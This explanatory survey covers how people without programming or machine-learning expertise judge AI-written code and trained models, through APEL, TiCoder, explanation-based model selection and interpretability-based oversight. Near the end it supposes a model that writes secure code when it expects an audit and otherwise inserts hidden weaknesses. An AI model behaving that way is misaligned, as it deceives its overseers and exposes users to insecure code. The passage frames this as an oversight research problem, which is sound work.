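SELECT first_name FROM pets WHERE kind = 'cat'
INTERSECT
SELECT first_name FROM pets WHERE kind = 'dog'

-- Query B
SELECT first_name FROM pets WHERE kind = 'cat'
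AND student_id IN
    (SELECT student_id FROM pets WHERE kind = 'dog')
```

Query A lists the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then keeps the names on both lists. It reads almost like the request, but it fails when two students share a first name. Query B is correct because it matches students by identity number.

Zhong and colleagues point out that even experts could miss this kind of error in the code, but anyone can see it in a table with two Alices.

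### How APEL finds a question and uses the answer

Zhong and colleagues' method, APEL, searches for such tables automatically. For each request, Codex, an early OpenAI language model for writing code, wrote 4,000 queries. The system discarded those that would not run and grouped those that gave the same results on 1,000 random databases. The 16 largest groups became the candidates, and each group's share of the sample became its starting probability.

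Next, the system looks for a database on which the likely candidates disagree. It generates many large random databases and keeps the one with the highest expected information gain. It then deletes 5% of the rows at a time. If a deletion makes the question less informative, the system tries a different one, up to 20 in all. The final database has at most 30 rows. The person sees the request, the database and up to six different outputs in random order, along with an option to reject them all.

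Choosing one question at a time in this way is a shortcut. In *Information-theoretic User Interaction*, Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020) showed that planning the shortest series of questions is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for large sets of candidates. They also showed that if the user never makes mistakes, the most informative next question is the one whose answer the system can least predict.

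The last step is to update the probabilities with Bayes' rule. Suppose Query A starts at 50%, Query B at 40%, and Query C, which lists everyone with a cat or a dog, at 10%. The tiny database contains Alice Jones, who has a dog, Alice Smith, who has a cat, and Ben Lee, who has both. Queries A and C return "Alice, Ben" and Query B returns "Ben". The person can choose either output or reject both.

Zhong and colleagues initially assumed that a person gives the correct answer 70% of the time and otherwise picks an option at random. A random pick from three options is right a third of the time, so the person picks the right option with probability 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 0.8 and each wrong option with probability 0.1.

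| Candidate | Probability before | Chance of the pick "Ben" if this candidate is right | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query A | 50% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 13% |
| Query B | 40% | 0.8 | 0.32 | 84% |
| Query C | 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 3% |

The products add up to 0.38, and dividing each one by 0.38 gives the last column. If a second question also separates Query B from the other two, another correct answer raises Query B's probability to 98%. The system stops asking once a candidate passes 90%, or after three questions.

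If the person had picked "Alice, Ben" by mistake, Query B would have dropped to 8%. Two correct answers after that would have brought it back to 84%. A system that deleted every candidate conflicting with an answer would have lost the right query for good.

### What the non-programmers achieved

Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students who had no computer science degree and had never used SQL. After a 12-minute video tutorial, the students worked through 240 requests from Spider, a widely used collection of English requests paired with queries written by database experts. On average, 2.5 students worked on each request, and each answered 1.84 questions about it. The databases they saw had about eight rows, while Spider's own sample databases average about 33,000.

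The students picked the correct output 72% of the time. The system combined their answers with Codex's starting probabilities and estimated each student's reliability from how often they agreed with the other students and with Codex. The table shows how often the resulting query was right.

| Difficulty of request | Codex alone | Non-programmers using APEL | Original experts | Candidate ceiling |
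|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 83% | 93% | 91% |
| Medium | 65% | 80% | 78% | 91% |
| Hard | 43% | 73% | 63% | 92% |
| Extra hard | 36% | 47% | 50% | 69% |
| All | 59% | 75% | 75% | 88% |

The non-programmers matched the experts overall and did better on the hard requests. This shows that people who cannot write a query can still supervise a system that does. It doesn't show that people judge outputs better than they judge code, because the experts had to write their queries without any candidates to choose from.

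The candidate ceiling was 88%, so when the right query was available, the process found it about 85% of the time. Zhong and colleagues also simulated a chooser who never makes mistakes, using a larger set of requests and treating Spider's own queries as correct. This chooser reached 91% against a ceiling of 94%. Tiny databases can therefore separate nearly all the candidates, and the students' wrong answers probably account for most of the gap between their result and the ceiling. Using several students per request helped make up for those mistakes, as accuracy was 67% with one randomly chosen student per request.

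Two of the researchers first used APEL on all 240 requests to decide which queries were right, and corrected 61 of Spider's queries. The lead researcher behind Spider endorsed the corrections, but the standard could still favour APEL because it was built with APEL.

The corrections show what experts overlook. For "Who is the youngest person?", the expert's query sorted people by age and returned the first row. APEL produced a table in which two people shared the lowest age, and the annotators wanted both names. Another query counted countries whose form of government was exactly "Republic", so it missed any that were a "Federal Republic". A third listed the number of concerts for each singer but left out singers who had given none. All three queries look sensible and work on most data, but each contains a decision about an unusual case that the expert probably didn't notice making.

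### Can people read the candidates?

APEL rests on the assumption that non-programmers cannot choose between programs by reading them. This is plausible, but Zhong and colleagues did not test it. Nobody in their study tried to choose by reading the code or an English description of it.

*I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence from 32 students who had taken one introductory programming course. For each task, a student read a description of a function and predicted what it should return for three inputs. The student then read code that a language model had written for the same problem and predicted what that code would return, after a warning that it might contain bugs.

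Students got all three outputs right in 59% of tasks when working from the description, but in 32.5% when working from the code. Even when they understood the description, they misread the code more often than not. They did worst on code with bugs. At least once, 29 of the 32 students gave the output that the description called for when the code would have returned something else.

Such mistakes are a serious problem for choosing by reading, because someone who sees the intended behaviour in whatever code they read will approve the wrong candidates along with the right one. The students in Zi and colleagues' study had some training, so people with none would presumably do worse. But 59% is a modest score for working out what a function ought to return. APEL's users have an easier task because they choose an output from a list instead of producing one.

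### FlashProg: descriptions and questions in one tool

*User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) makes a fairer comparison by giving the same people both kinds of help in FlashProg, a tool for extracting data from documents. The user highlights a few examples of the text they want, and the tool finds programs that fit them. As many as 10³⁰ programs can fit, so the top-ranked one is often not what the user meant.

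The study compared three versions of FlashProg. In the basic version, users could only look at the extracted data and add or remove highlights. The second added a program view, which described the top-ranked program in English and offered up to five alternatives for each part of it. The third added questions. It ran the top-ranked program and some close alternatives on the document, found the first place where their results differed, and asked the user which text to highlight.

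Twenty-nine people, nearly all of whom could program, completed three tasks, using a different version for each. The documents were a list of banks, a page of Amazon search results and a log from a bioinformatics experiment. People made fewer errors with the questions (p = 0.01) or the program view (p = 0.06) than with the basic version, though the program view result misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The two kinds of help did not differ significantly, and neither changed how long the tasks took.

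FlashProg therefore doesn't show that seeing behaviour leads to better choices than reading descriptions, though people were much more willing to answer questions than to use the program view. When the questions were available, 93% of participants used them, compared with 45% for the program view. Fifteen people rated the questions more useful, and four preferred the program view. Of the 13 who used the program view, nine did not report trying any of the alternatives. Mayer and colleagues suggest that the program view may have reduced errors simply because people spent longer looking at the screen.

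The English descriptions were also hard to understand. One described a piece of text as ending "at the first occurrence of end of Camel Case in the second line". Programmers normally use "camel case" for names like "firstName", but FlashProg also applied it to ordinary surnames such as "Wang". The program view also did not test reading alone, because users could hover over an alternative to see what it would extract.

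More than 50 other people started the study but gave up. The error counts include the tasks they finished, but the ratings come only from the 29 who stayed. People who finish three data extraction tasks may be more patient than most, so the figures could overstate how willing ordinary users would be to use either method.

### TiCoder: judging code through tests

In the FlashProg study the user was building the program, but programmers now often pick from several finished suggestions written by a language model. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) studied this situation in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, using a system called TiCoder. Before showing any code, TiCoder shows the user a *test*, which consists of an input and a proposed output, and asks whether the output is right. It picks the test that comes closest to splitting the candidates in half, then deletes the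 candidates that conflict with the user's answer.

Fifteen programmers, a mix of Microsoft staff and PhD students, each completed three tasks, using a different version of the assistant for each. For each task, GPT-3.5 had written four faulty Python functions, and the researchers added a correct one. Participants had to find the correct function or say there wasn't one.

| What participants did before seeing the code | Correct choices | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
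|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Judged two tests as right or wrong | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Supplied the output for two inputs | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

When people judged tests, their share of correct choices more than doubled (p = 0.001). The improvement from supplying outputs was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in time. Both versions with tests significantly reduced mental load.

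The tests removed only one or two of the five functions. Someone guessing among the rest would be right at most a third of the time, so the shorter list cannot explain the whole improvement. The tests probably also helped people understand the task. One task involved an "increasing contiguous subsequence", and participants without tests struggled even to ask what this meant until they thought of an example.

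All participants could run the functions, so this was not a pure comparison between reading and seeing behaviour. But running a program is of limited use to someone who doesn't know which inputs to try, and participants without TiCoder's tests had to think of revealing inputs themselves. One participant who chose wrongly didn't run any code. Two others wrote tests, but none exposed the bug.

The form of the question also affected people's answers. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. APEL's format should reduce this risk because it shows the rival outputs side by side.

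TiCoder has no protection against mistakes like this. If a user wrongly rejects a test, TiCoder deletes every function that passes it, including all the correct ones. Fakhoury and colleagues call this a critical risk and recommend letting users skip tests they are unsure about.

They also ran TiCoder on 427 short programming problems with a simulated user who never made mistakes. GPT-4's first suggestion was right 67% of the time. Most of the benefit came from the first question, which raised this to 82%, while five questions raised it to 84%. Choosing perfectly among 100 suggestions per problem would have reached 87%.

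### When programmers read anyway

An editor can also help people see what code does by displaying its workings as it runs. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, asked 17 programmers to evaluate five AI suggestions for each of two tasks. Eight used an editor that continuously showed the values a program computed on each line. The other nine had to run the code and print any values they wanted to see.

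All six failures to judge the suggestions correctly were in the group without the display. Three people accepted faulty code, and in the other three cases time ran out before the person finished checking. With so few participants, the difference between the groups was not significant on either task (p = 0.206).

One of the errors shows how a description can mislead. The task was to find the most common pair of letters in a text and settle ties alphabetically. A participant chose a suggestion partly because a comment in its code correctly stated the rule for ties, but the code did not follow that rule.

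Some evidence favours reading. *Programming Not Only by Example* (2017) let programmers respond to a proposed program either with more examples or with feedback on particular parts of the code. They preferred to comment on the code 66% of the time, and on average they did so about twice as fast. The paper also proves that examples alone cannot rule out certain unwanted operations. People who understand the code can sometimes point to the problem directly instead of looking for an input that reveals it. But these preference and speed results don't measure accuracy, and participants in Ferdowsi and colleagues' study also liked to skim the code first.

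### What newer studies add

Language models have improved greatly since Codex, but fluent code can still be hard to check. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) compared people who wrote SQL by hand with people who had a language model write it, 20 in all. The second group still had to work out whether each query was right. They saved about 212 seconds per query, but their estimated accuracy was 18 percentage points lower. The sample was too small to tell whether this drop in accuracy was real.

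Stronger models can also help with the checking. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 16 people faulty queries that even database experts would find difficult. The participants, half of whom had less than a year's experience with SQL, completed 74% of the tasks with ChatGPT (GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5) and 31% with only a search engine. Sullivan and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory because each person did up to three tasks with the model and one without.

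Nearly three quarters of the participants' messages to ChatGPT asked for an explanation or help with a limited step, rather than a diagnosis or a fix. Reading with a capable assistant is clearly different from reading alone, which weakens the case for hiding the code from users. But these participants were repairing one query at a time, not choosing between candidates, and they could run the query on a real database. The assistant was also already good at finding the errors without them.

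In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a public website where people compare code from two language models by running it, and collected about 4,700 votes. Most language models used as judges agreed with these votes more often when they could see both the code and the results of running it. The voters always had the results, so the study doesn't show how they would have voted from the code alone.

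Many of the questions in APEL's study served to catch errors, because Codex's first choice was wrong for 41% of the requests. As models make fewer errors, more of the disagreement between candidates should come from ambiguity in the request. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example "Find the shared elements from two lists". If the lists are 1, 1, 2 and 1, 1, 3, the answer could be 1 or it could be 1, 1. The programs that produce these answers may both be free of bugs, and even a more capable model cannot determine which one the user wants. But a user who sees the two outputs can immediately pick the right one.

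### When there is no good example

APEL and TiCoder depend on finding inputs that separate the candidates and that people can judge. A small input can still be hard to judge. Some of APEL's questions required students to add numbers like 170,115 and 50,456, or to average eight nine-digit numbers. APEL treats these questions as simple because it measures difficulty by the number of rows.

Other inputs separate the candidates only because they are unrealistic. Sorting people by date of birth and by age should give opposite orders, but APEL found a table where they did not, because the ages did not match the birthdays. A student has no sensible basis for answering from such a table, and the difference between the queries would not matter with accurate data. Random databases can also contain plainly false facts, such as the United States being in Asia. Zhong and colleagues reduced the problem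 by taking values from real databases and keeping existing rows together where possible.

Sometimes the right answer is not among the options. One question was which recording company was founded first, but the table gave only the founding dates of orchestras. The expert's query returned the company that worked with the oldest orchestra. The best answer was that the table didn't contain enough information, but APEL had no such option. In another case, a student had to count Kyle's friends in a table with two people called Kyle. Students could report that a question was ambiguous, but the system did not use their comments to update its probabilities.

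Finding an input also takes time. APEL took up to several minutes for each database, and for seven of the 240 requests it could not prepare all the possible follow-up questions within 40 minutes. The researchers prepared the questions in advance, which would not be possible when a user has just typed a request. Outside databases, they tested APEL only on short text-matching rules, with simulated users. TiCoder has a language model write the tests, which works for a wider range of programs but depends on the model producing a revealing case. Fakhoury and colleagues also expect trouble with software that needs elaborate set-up before testing.

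Even a perfect search would miss differences that don't affect a program's output. APEL treats programs that return the same outputs as a single candidate, so it cannot help a user choose the faster or more readable one.

FlashProg takes its questions from the user's own document, which avoids artificial inputs but limits the questions to situations that occur there. A scheduling assistant that took its questions from last year's diary would have the same limitation.

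## Can people pick the better model from explanations alone?

For most users, programs that always give the same outputs are interchangeable, so APEL loses little by treating them as one candidate. Trained models are harder to compare, because two image classifiers can give the same answers on every photograph a developer has and still differ on photographs taken later. Without an example on which they differ, such as the cow in the desert, the developer can only compare explanations of how each classifier reaches its answers.

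In an experiment called a *model selection task*, participants see several trained models, usually with explanations of a few of the models' decisions, and pick the one they expect to work best on new data. People tend to succeed when the flaw in the worse model is large, visible and already suspected. Otherwise they tend to favour explanations that match their own beliefs about the task, and sometimes do no better than guessing.

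### The original task

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used model selection to test LIME, their method for explaining a single prediction of any classifier. LIME removes random words from a text, or greys out random patches of a picture, and records how the classifier's answer changes. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting versions closer to the original more heavily, and shows the user the few words or patches with the largest weights.

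The classifiers in the experiment sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. Some words in the training posts were misleading clues to the topic. For example, "Posting", a header word unrelated to religion, appeared in 22% of the posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. One classifier learned from the original posts, and the other learned from a version in which Ribeiro and colleagues had removed many of the misleading words.

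| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who went by the usual test score would pick the wrong classifier. The participants were crowd workers who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. They saw both classifiers' explanations side by side, with up to six highlighted words for each of six posts. Ribeiro and colleagues tried four versions of the task with 100 people each, varying the explanation method and how the system chose the posts. People were good at identifying the better classifier in all four versions, and did best with LIME and with posts that together covered as many of the important words as possible.

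In a second test, 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning judged a classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained it on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The students first saw ten of its predictions, including two mistakes: a husky in snow that it called a wolf, and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. At this point 10 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. After they saw which patches LIME highlighted, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

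The explanations seem to have helped, but the two mistakes also helped reveal the problem, and nearly half the students had found it from them before seeing any explanations. The test also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look.

### Three classifiers with identical answers

In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed 60 participants five images on which three image classifiers gave the same answers, so only the explanations differed. Participants picked the classifier they thought would be most accurate on new images. The classifiers label 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5% of standard test images correctly, and someone guessing would pick the best one a third of the time. The participants came from fields such as psychology, business and biology, and none had taken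 part in research on AI explanations before.

Each person saw one of four kinds of explanation:

- LIME highlights the patches of the image that matter most to the answer.
- Grad-CAM lays a smooth heat map over the regions that most support the answer.
- Integrated Gradients scores every pixel by adding up how strongly the answer responds to it as the picture changes from a blank image to the real one.
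- SHAP divides the credit for the answer among the parts of the image, with different colours for parts that support it and parts that count against it.

After choosing, a third of the participants spent 15 minutes studying an explanation on their own. Another third discussed it with LLaVA-1.5, a model that can talk about images. The rest discussed it with EMCEE, a version of LLaVA-1.5 that Zhang and colleagues trained on practice conversations the model had generated itself. A filter first removed statements that looked false from those conversations. Everyone then repeated the selection task. The table shows the share of correct choices before and after.

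| Explanation | Studied alone | Talked to LLaVA-1.5 | Talked to EMCEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 20% → 24% | 24% → 28% | 20% → 44% |
| LIME | 36% → 32% | 36% → 44% | 36% → 52% |
| SHAP | 44% → 48% | 48% → 60% | 48% → 80% |
| Grad-CAM | 80% → 84% | 76% → 84% | 80% → 92% |

People's accuracy depended heavily on the kind of explanation. If mistakes are split evenly between the two wrong classifiers, a pick that is right 80% of the time gives 0.66 bits of information, while one that is right 36% of the time gives almost none. With Integrated Gradients, people did worse than guessing, so the weaker classifiers' pixel scores may have looked better to them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM did well because its heat maps are more intuitive.

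Conversation also helped. Averaged over the four methods, accuracy rose from 46% to 67% for people who talked to EMCEE and from 46% to 54% for those who talked to LLaVA-1.5. It hardly changed for those who studied alone, which suggests the improvement did not come from practice or extra time. People asked many basic questions, such as what a deep learning model is or what the colours in a SHAP image mean. EMCEE helped even though annotators found factual errors in about one in six of the answers they checked.

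These percentages are very uncertain because each cell of the table is based on only five people. In the group that later discussed SHAP with EMCEE, individual scores before the conversation varied so much that few were close to the average of 48%.

The choice of images also made the task easier than it would normally be. Zhang and colleagues picked images for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanations, meaning that the highlighted parts were distinctive of the animal or object and not of its surroundings. They did this to test whether people understood the explanations, and they acknowledge that explanations don't always reflect how a model works or help people choose between models. Picking the explanation that looked most sensible was therefore a good strategy in this experiment, but the results don't show how well it would work on images picked at random.

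Participants' sense of understanding was a poor guide to their accuracy. After talking to EMCEE, people with LIME explanations rated their understanding at 5.2 out of 7, and people with Grad-CAM explanations rated theirs at 5.4. The LIME group chose correctly 52% of the time and the Grad-CAM group 92%. A system therefore could not estimate how reliable people's picks are by asking how well they understood.

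### Belief bias

People may pick the sensible-looking explanation because of *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic. Suppose all birds are animals and no animals can fly. It follows that no birds can fly, but people are more likely to reject this argument than the same argument about cats, because they know that birds fly.

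González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, argue that belief bias affects model selection. They point out that the LIME experiment compared only one pair of classifiers, one that clearly departed from common sense and one that didn't. Participants could succeed by rejecting whatever looked odd, which would not work if both models looked roughly right.

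The experiment tested the idea with three models that answer questions by finding the answer in a Wikipedia passage. One was strong. The second scored about 20 points lower on a standard measure of accuracy. The third always answered with the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appeared. Forty-eight crowd workers saw the ten words that mattered most to each of two models and picked the model they thought would do better. Half of the comparisons used Integrated Gradients to choose the words, and the other half used a simpler method based on how sensitive the answer is to each word.

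| Comparison | Simple gradients | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model against silly rule | 89% | 95% |
| Strong model against weaker model | 85% | 52% |

With Integrated Gradients, people picked the better model almost every time when the gap between the models was large, but did no better than guessing when it was smaller. In about half of their comments on the harder comparison, they complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant, compared with about 15% for simple gradients. González and colleagues leave open whether Integrated Gradients described the models' workings more faithfully. If it did, the more accurate explanations led people to worse choices, because a good model may rely on words that a person would not.

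Explanations can still be useful despite belief bias. The simple method still led to 85% accuracy on the harder comparison. In a separate experiment, González and colleagues asked people to predict what a model would answer. Without explanations, people predicted the silly model's answer only 16% of the time, even though they saw its actual answer after every question. They gave the correct answer to the question three times as often. With highlighted words, they predicted the silly model's answer 58% or 69% of the time, depending on the method. Explanations therefore helped people set aside their own view of the right answer when predicting the model's.

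Not every study finds that people look for confirmation. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) gave some people explanations that conflicted with each other. These people found the explanations useful, but their accuracy did not improve. Conflicting explanations also did not make people any more likely to keep their first opinion than other explanations did, because people mostly kept it whatever they saw.

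### Flaws that people see but do not mind

People may not think less of a model even when they can see its flaw. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks, together with an AI's decision about whether each situation was dangerous. The explanation for each decision was five other photographs that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five showed somebody close to the tracks, as in the original, the AI was using distance; if the distances varied, it was ignoring distance. The AI was simulated, so Müller and Klausing could control exactly what it appeared to rely on.

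Participants rated how well the AI had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Feature | Average rating when all five photographs matched the original | Average rating when the feature varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person was doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People sensibly preferred an AI that used the three relevant features. An AI that also needs a particular background is likely to fail elsewhere, so participants should have rated the AI lower when the background was always the same, but their ratings did not differ significantly. Forty participants (68%) gave ratings less than five points apart, 14 preferred the repeated background, and 5 preferred varied backgrounds.

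A video at the start had warned participants that the photographs could be too similar to the original, which would raise doubts about whether the AI could recognise other images. But when the AI seemed to ignore distance and take account of what the person was doing, participants even rated it higher if the background was always the same. A model that relies on the background instead of something important has learned a shortcut.

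Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have asked which features matter to danger, which is an easier question than what the AI was using. The background doesn't matter to danger, so they ignored it. That makes sense when judging whether a railway is dangerous, but it misses the fault in the AI.

The participants were neither railway nor AI experts, and they rated one set of photographs at a time. They might have noticed a repeated background more easily if they had seen it next to a varied one. But in practice, the flaw would probably be less obvious than an identical background. For example, all the photographs might show sunny weather.

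An earlier experiment had a similar result with heat maps. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 people to guess the ages of faces with help from a model. Everyone who saw the model's predictions saw the same ones, but some people got heat maps from that model, some got heat maps from a faulty model that relied partly on the background, and some got random blobs that avoided the face. The bad heat maps did not significantly reduce how closely people followed the predictions. People rated how understandable and reasonable the explanations were, giving the real ones 5.37 out of 7, the faulty ones 5.05 and the random ones 4.71. One participant noticed that the AI was bad at recognising facial features, but accepted its guesses because they sounded about right.

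Participants in a model selection task could not reason like this if every model gave the same answers. The study by Chu and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence about trust than about choosing between models. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) criticizes experiments of this kind for using images, which people can judge for themselves, so intuition can make up for a poor explanation. It also notes that these experiments compare correct explanations with deliberately misleading ones, although real explanations can be partly right.

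Researchers need to test what people do with an explanation, not just ask whether they like it. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports that most explanations make users more satisfied, whether or not the explanations are good.

### Flaws that nobody suspects

The students who judged the wolf classifier could guess that snow was a problem, but a developer may not know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who has to check a model that diagnoses arthritis from X-rays. The engineer doesn't know that the model relies on a tag the hospital prints on its images.

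They planted such cues in the training data of several models: a text tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. They then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some were told which misleading cues the classifier might be using. The table gives the median ratings.

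| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the cues and had concept scores rejected the faulty model. These scores come from TCAV, a method that measures how much a model relies on a concept the user has defined in advance, such as "hospital tag". Users can therefore use it only to confirm a problem they already suspect.

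Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked when people did not know about the cue. This may be too pessimistic when the task is to choose between models. With heat maps or concept scores, these people still gave the sound model a median rating of 4 and the faulty one a median of 3. A one-point difference is not enough to reject a model, but someone who saw both models side by side might have picked the right one, which the study did not test.

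The heat maps themselves were also faulty. When Adebayo and colleagues tested them by computer, the maps marked the tag when the model relied on it, but also, to a considerable extent, when it did not. They did poorly with the blurred background. Ribeiro and colleagues had anticipated this kind of difficulty, pointing out that highlighted patches cannot explain a model that labels every sepia photograph "retro". Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, offers a more general reason: a heat map shows which parts of an image a model uses, but not what it detects there. He reports that heat maps are good enough to find biases in simple cases but are of little use in complicated ones. This fits the results of *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, in which Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested heat maps on 1,150 people and found that their usefulness varied widely between three realistic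 tasks.

The choice of images matters as much as the choice of method. Adebayo and colleagues advise explaining an image that contains the suspected cue, because explanations of ordinary images give no clear sign of it. But a developer who has such an image may not need the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues identified faulty models by adding the cue to images and counting how often the answer changed to the one associated with the cue. They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time and sound if less than 10%.

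A later paper, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all. Its evidence is a computed measure of how well explanations separate faulty models from sound ones. This suggests that the explanations contain the information, but people still have to notice it.

### More detail can make mistakes harder to catch

Showing people more of a model's workings does not necessarily help. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the model's predictions were the same in all the cases the researchers compared. Some people saw the model's formula, a weighted sum of either two or eight features such as floor area, while others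 saw only its prediction.

People who saw the two-feature formula were better at predicting the model's output but worse at catching a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula, including the $350,000 figure, stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment with prices a tenth as high had the same result.

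The likely reason is that people busy with the formula did not notice that the apartment was odd. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with the formula then corrected its mistakes better than before. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

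Nobody in these experiments chose between models, and the finding about mistakes comes mainly from one made-up apartment. Still, the formula was about as readable as a model can be, and the information people needed was on the screen. They used it after something drew their attention to the unusual case.

Readable explanations can also lead people to believe things that the explanations do not support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people accurate explanations of simple models and asked them to judge some statements that the explanation supported and others that it did not address. People most often read too much into the explanations they understood best, such as a ranking of the most important features. Those who made this mistake were more confident than those who recognised the limits of the explanation.

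*Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a common version of the problem, in which people take an explanation of one prediction as evidence about the whole model. Participants in model selection tasks have to do this, because they see how a few images or posts were classified and must judge how well each model will classify the rest. But LIME's explanations, for instance, are meant to be accurate only for inputs similar to the one being explained.

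Recent experiments suggest that explanations still make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, but their confidence went up. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) found, in an extreme case, that adding information to a highly discriminatory model's explanation led people to support the model without good reason. It also describes a "halo effect", in which people assume that a model is as good as its explanation. This would be a serious problem when people choose between models, because they could pick the one with the most polished explanation.

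### Directing attention to the right cases

The successful experiments suggest that it helps to choose carefully which cases people see. LIME worked best with posts that covered many important words, and a short note made up for the harm from the apartment formula. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) applies the same idea to explanations that consist of similar examples from the training data. The usual method shows the examples closest to the input overall, while the new one chooses them using the features that matter to the prediction. Non-experts who saw the new method's examples rated wrong predictions as less correct on average (2.49 against 2.83) and right predictions about the same (4.33 against 4.35). The improvement is modest, but it shows that explanations can make people more critical of wrong predictions without making them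 distrust right ones.

A computer can also look for suspicious cues and check them against the model's behaviour, so that people do not have to spot them. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers. For each possible cue, it finds training texts that contain the cue but belong to a different category from the one the cue suggests. In the religion example, these would be posts about Christianity that contain the word "Posting". If the classifier labels these posts atheist more often than it does posts without the word, it is probably relying on the word. The system then tests the remaining cues on altered texts.

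The first step needs examples in which the cue and the correct answer disagree. Only about 1% of the posts containing "Posting" were about Christianity, which might be enough in a large collection. The wolf classifier's training photographs contained no such examples, so somebody would have had to find or make a picture of a husky in the snow.

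## Can inspecting the internals separate models that give identical answers?

A photograph of a husky in the snow would have shown that the wolf classifier relied on snow, but sometimes nobody can find or make such an example. Suppose every chest X-ray that shows pneumonia comes from one hospital and every healthy one from another. A classifier that recognises the disease and one that recognises the hospital would agree on every image. Somebody would have to move sick patients between hospitals to get an image on which they differ.

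In *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, Marks (2024) framed telling such models apart as a research problem and proposed looking inside them. This has worked on a small example, where the judges were researchers who knew what they were looking for.

### The problem

Two classifiers are trained for a task described in words, such as "say whether this X-ray shows pneumonia", and they give the same answer to every input in an ambiguous part of the data. One does the intended task, while the other relies on a feature that is only correlated with the right answer, so the first is more accurate over the full range of inputs. The overseer has to identify the more accurate classifier without any labelled input on which the two disagree, since one such input would be enough to tell them apart.

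In the *hard* version, the overseer has no inputs for the task beyond the ambiguous ones. In the *relaxed* version, the overseer also has inputs on which the classifiers disagree, but no labels for them. Training classifier heads to disagree requires at least the relaxed version, because the heads learn to differ on unlabelled inputs. Marks would rather see progress on the hard version, since he is not sure developers will have many inputs on which the classifiers disagree. Both versions allow unrelated data, such as the text a language model was first trained on.

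Even careful grading cannot help here, because a grade on an input where the candidates agree doesn't show which one is right.

Marks also considers more capable systems, such as a model that writes secure code when it expects a close audit and otherwise inserts hidden weaknesses. If it can recognise every test, it will pass them all, just as a trustworthy model would. He proposes *cognition-based oversight*, judging a model by how it arrives at its outputs instead of by the outputs.

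### How SHIFT works

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried this on short professional biographies. They trained a classifier, a simple formula applied to the internal activity of the small language model Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so profession and gender fitted the labels equally well.

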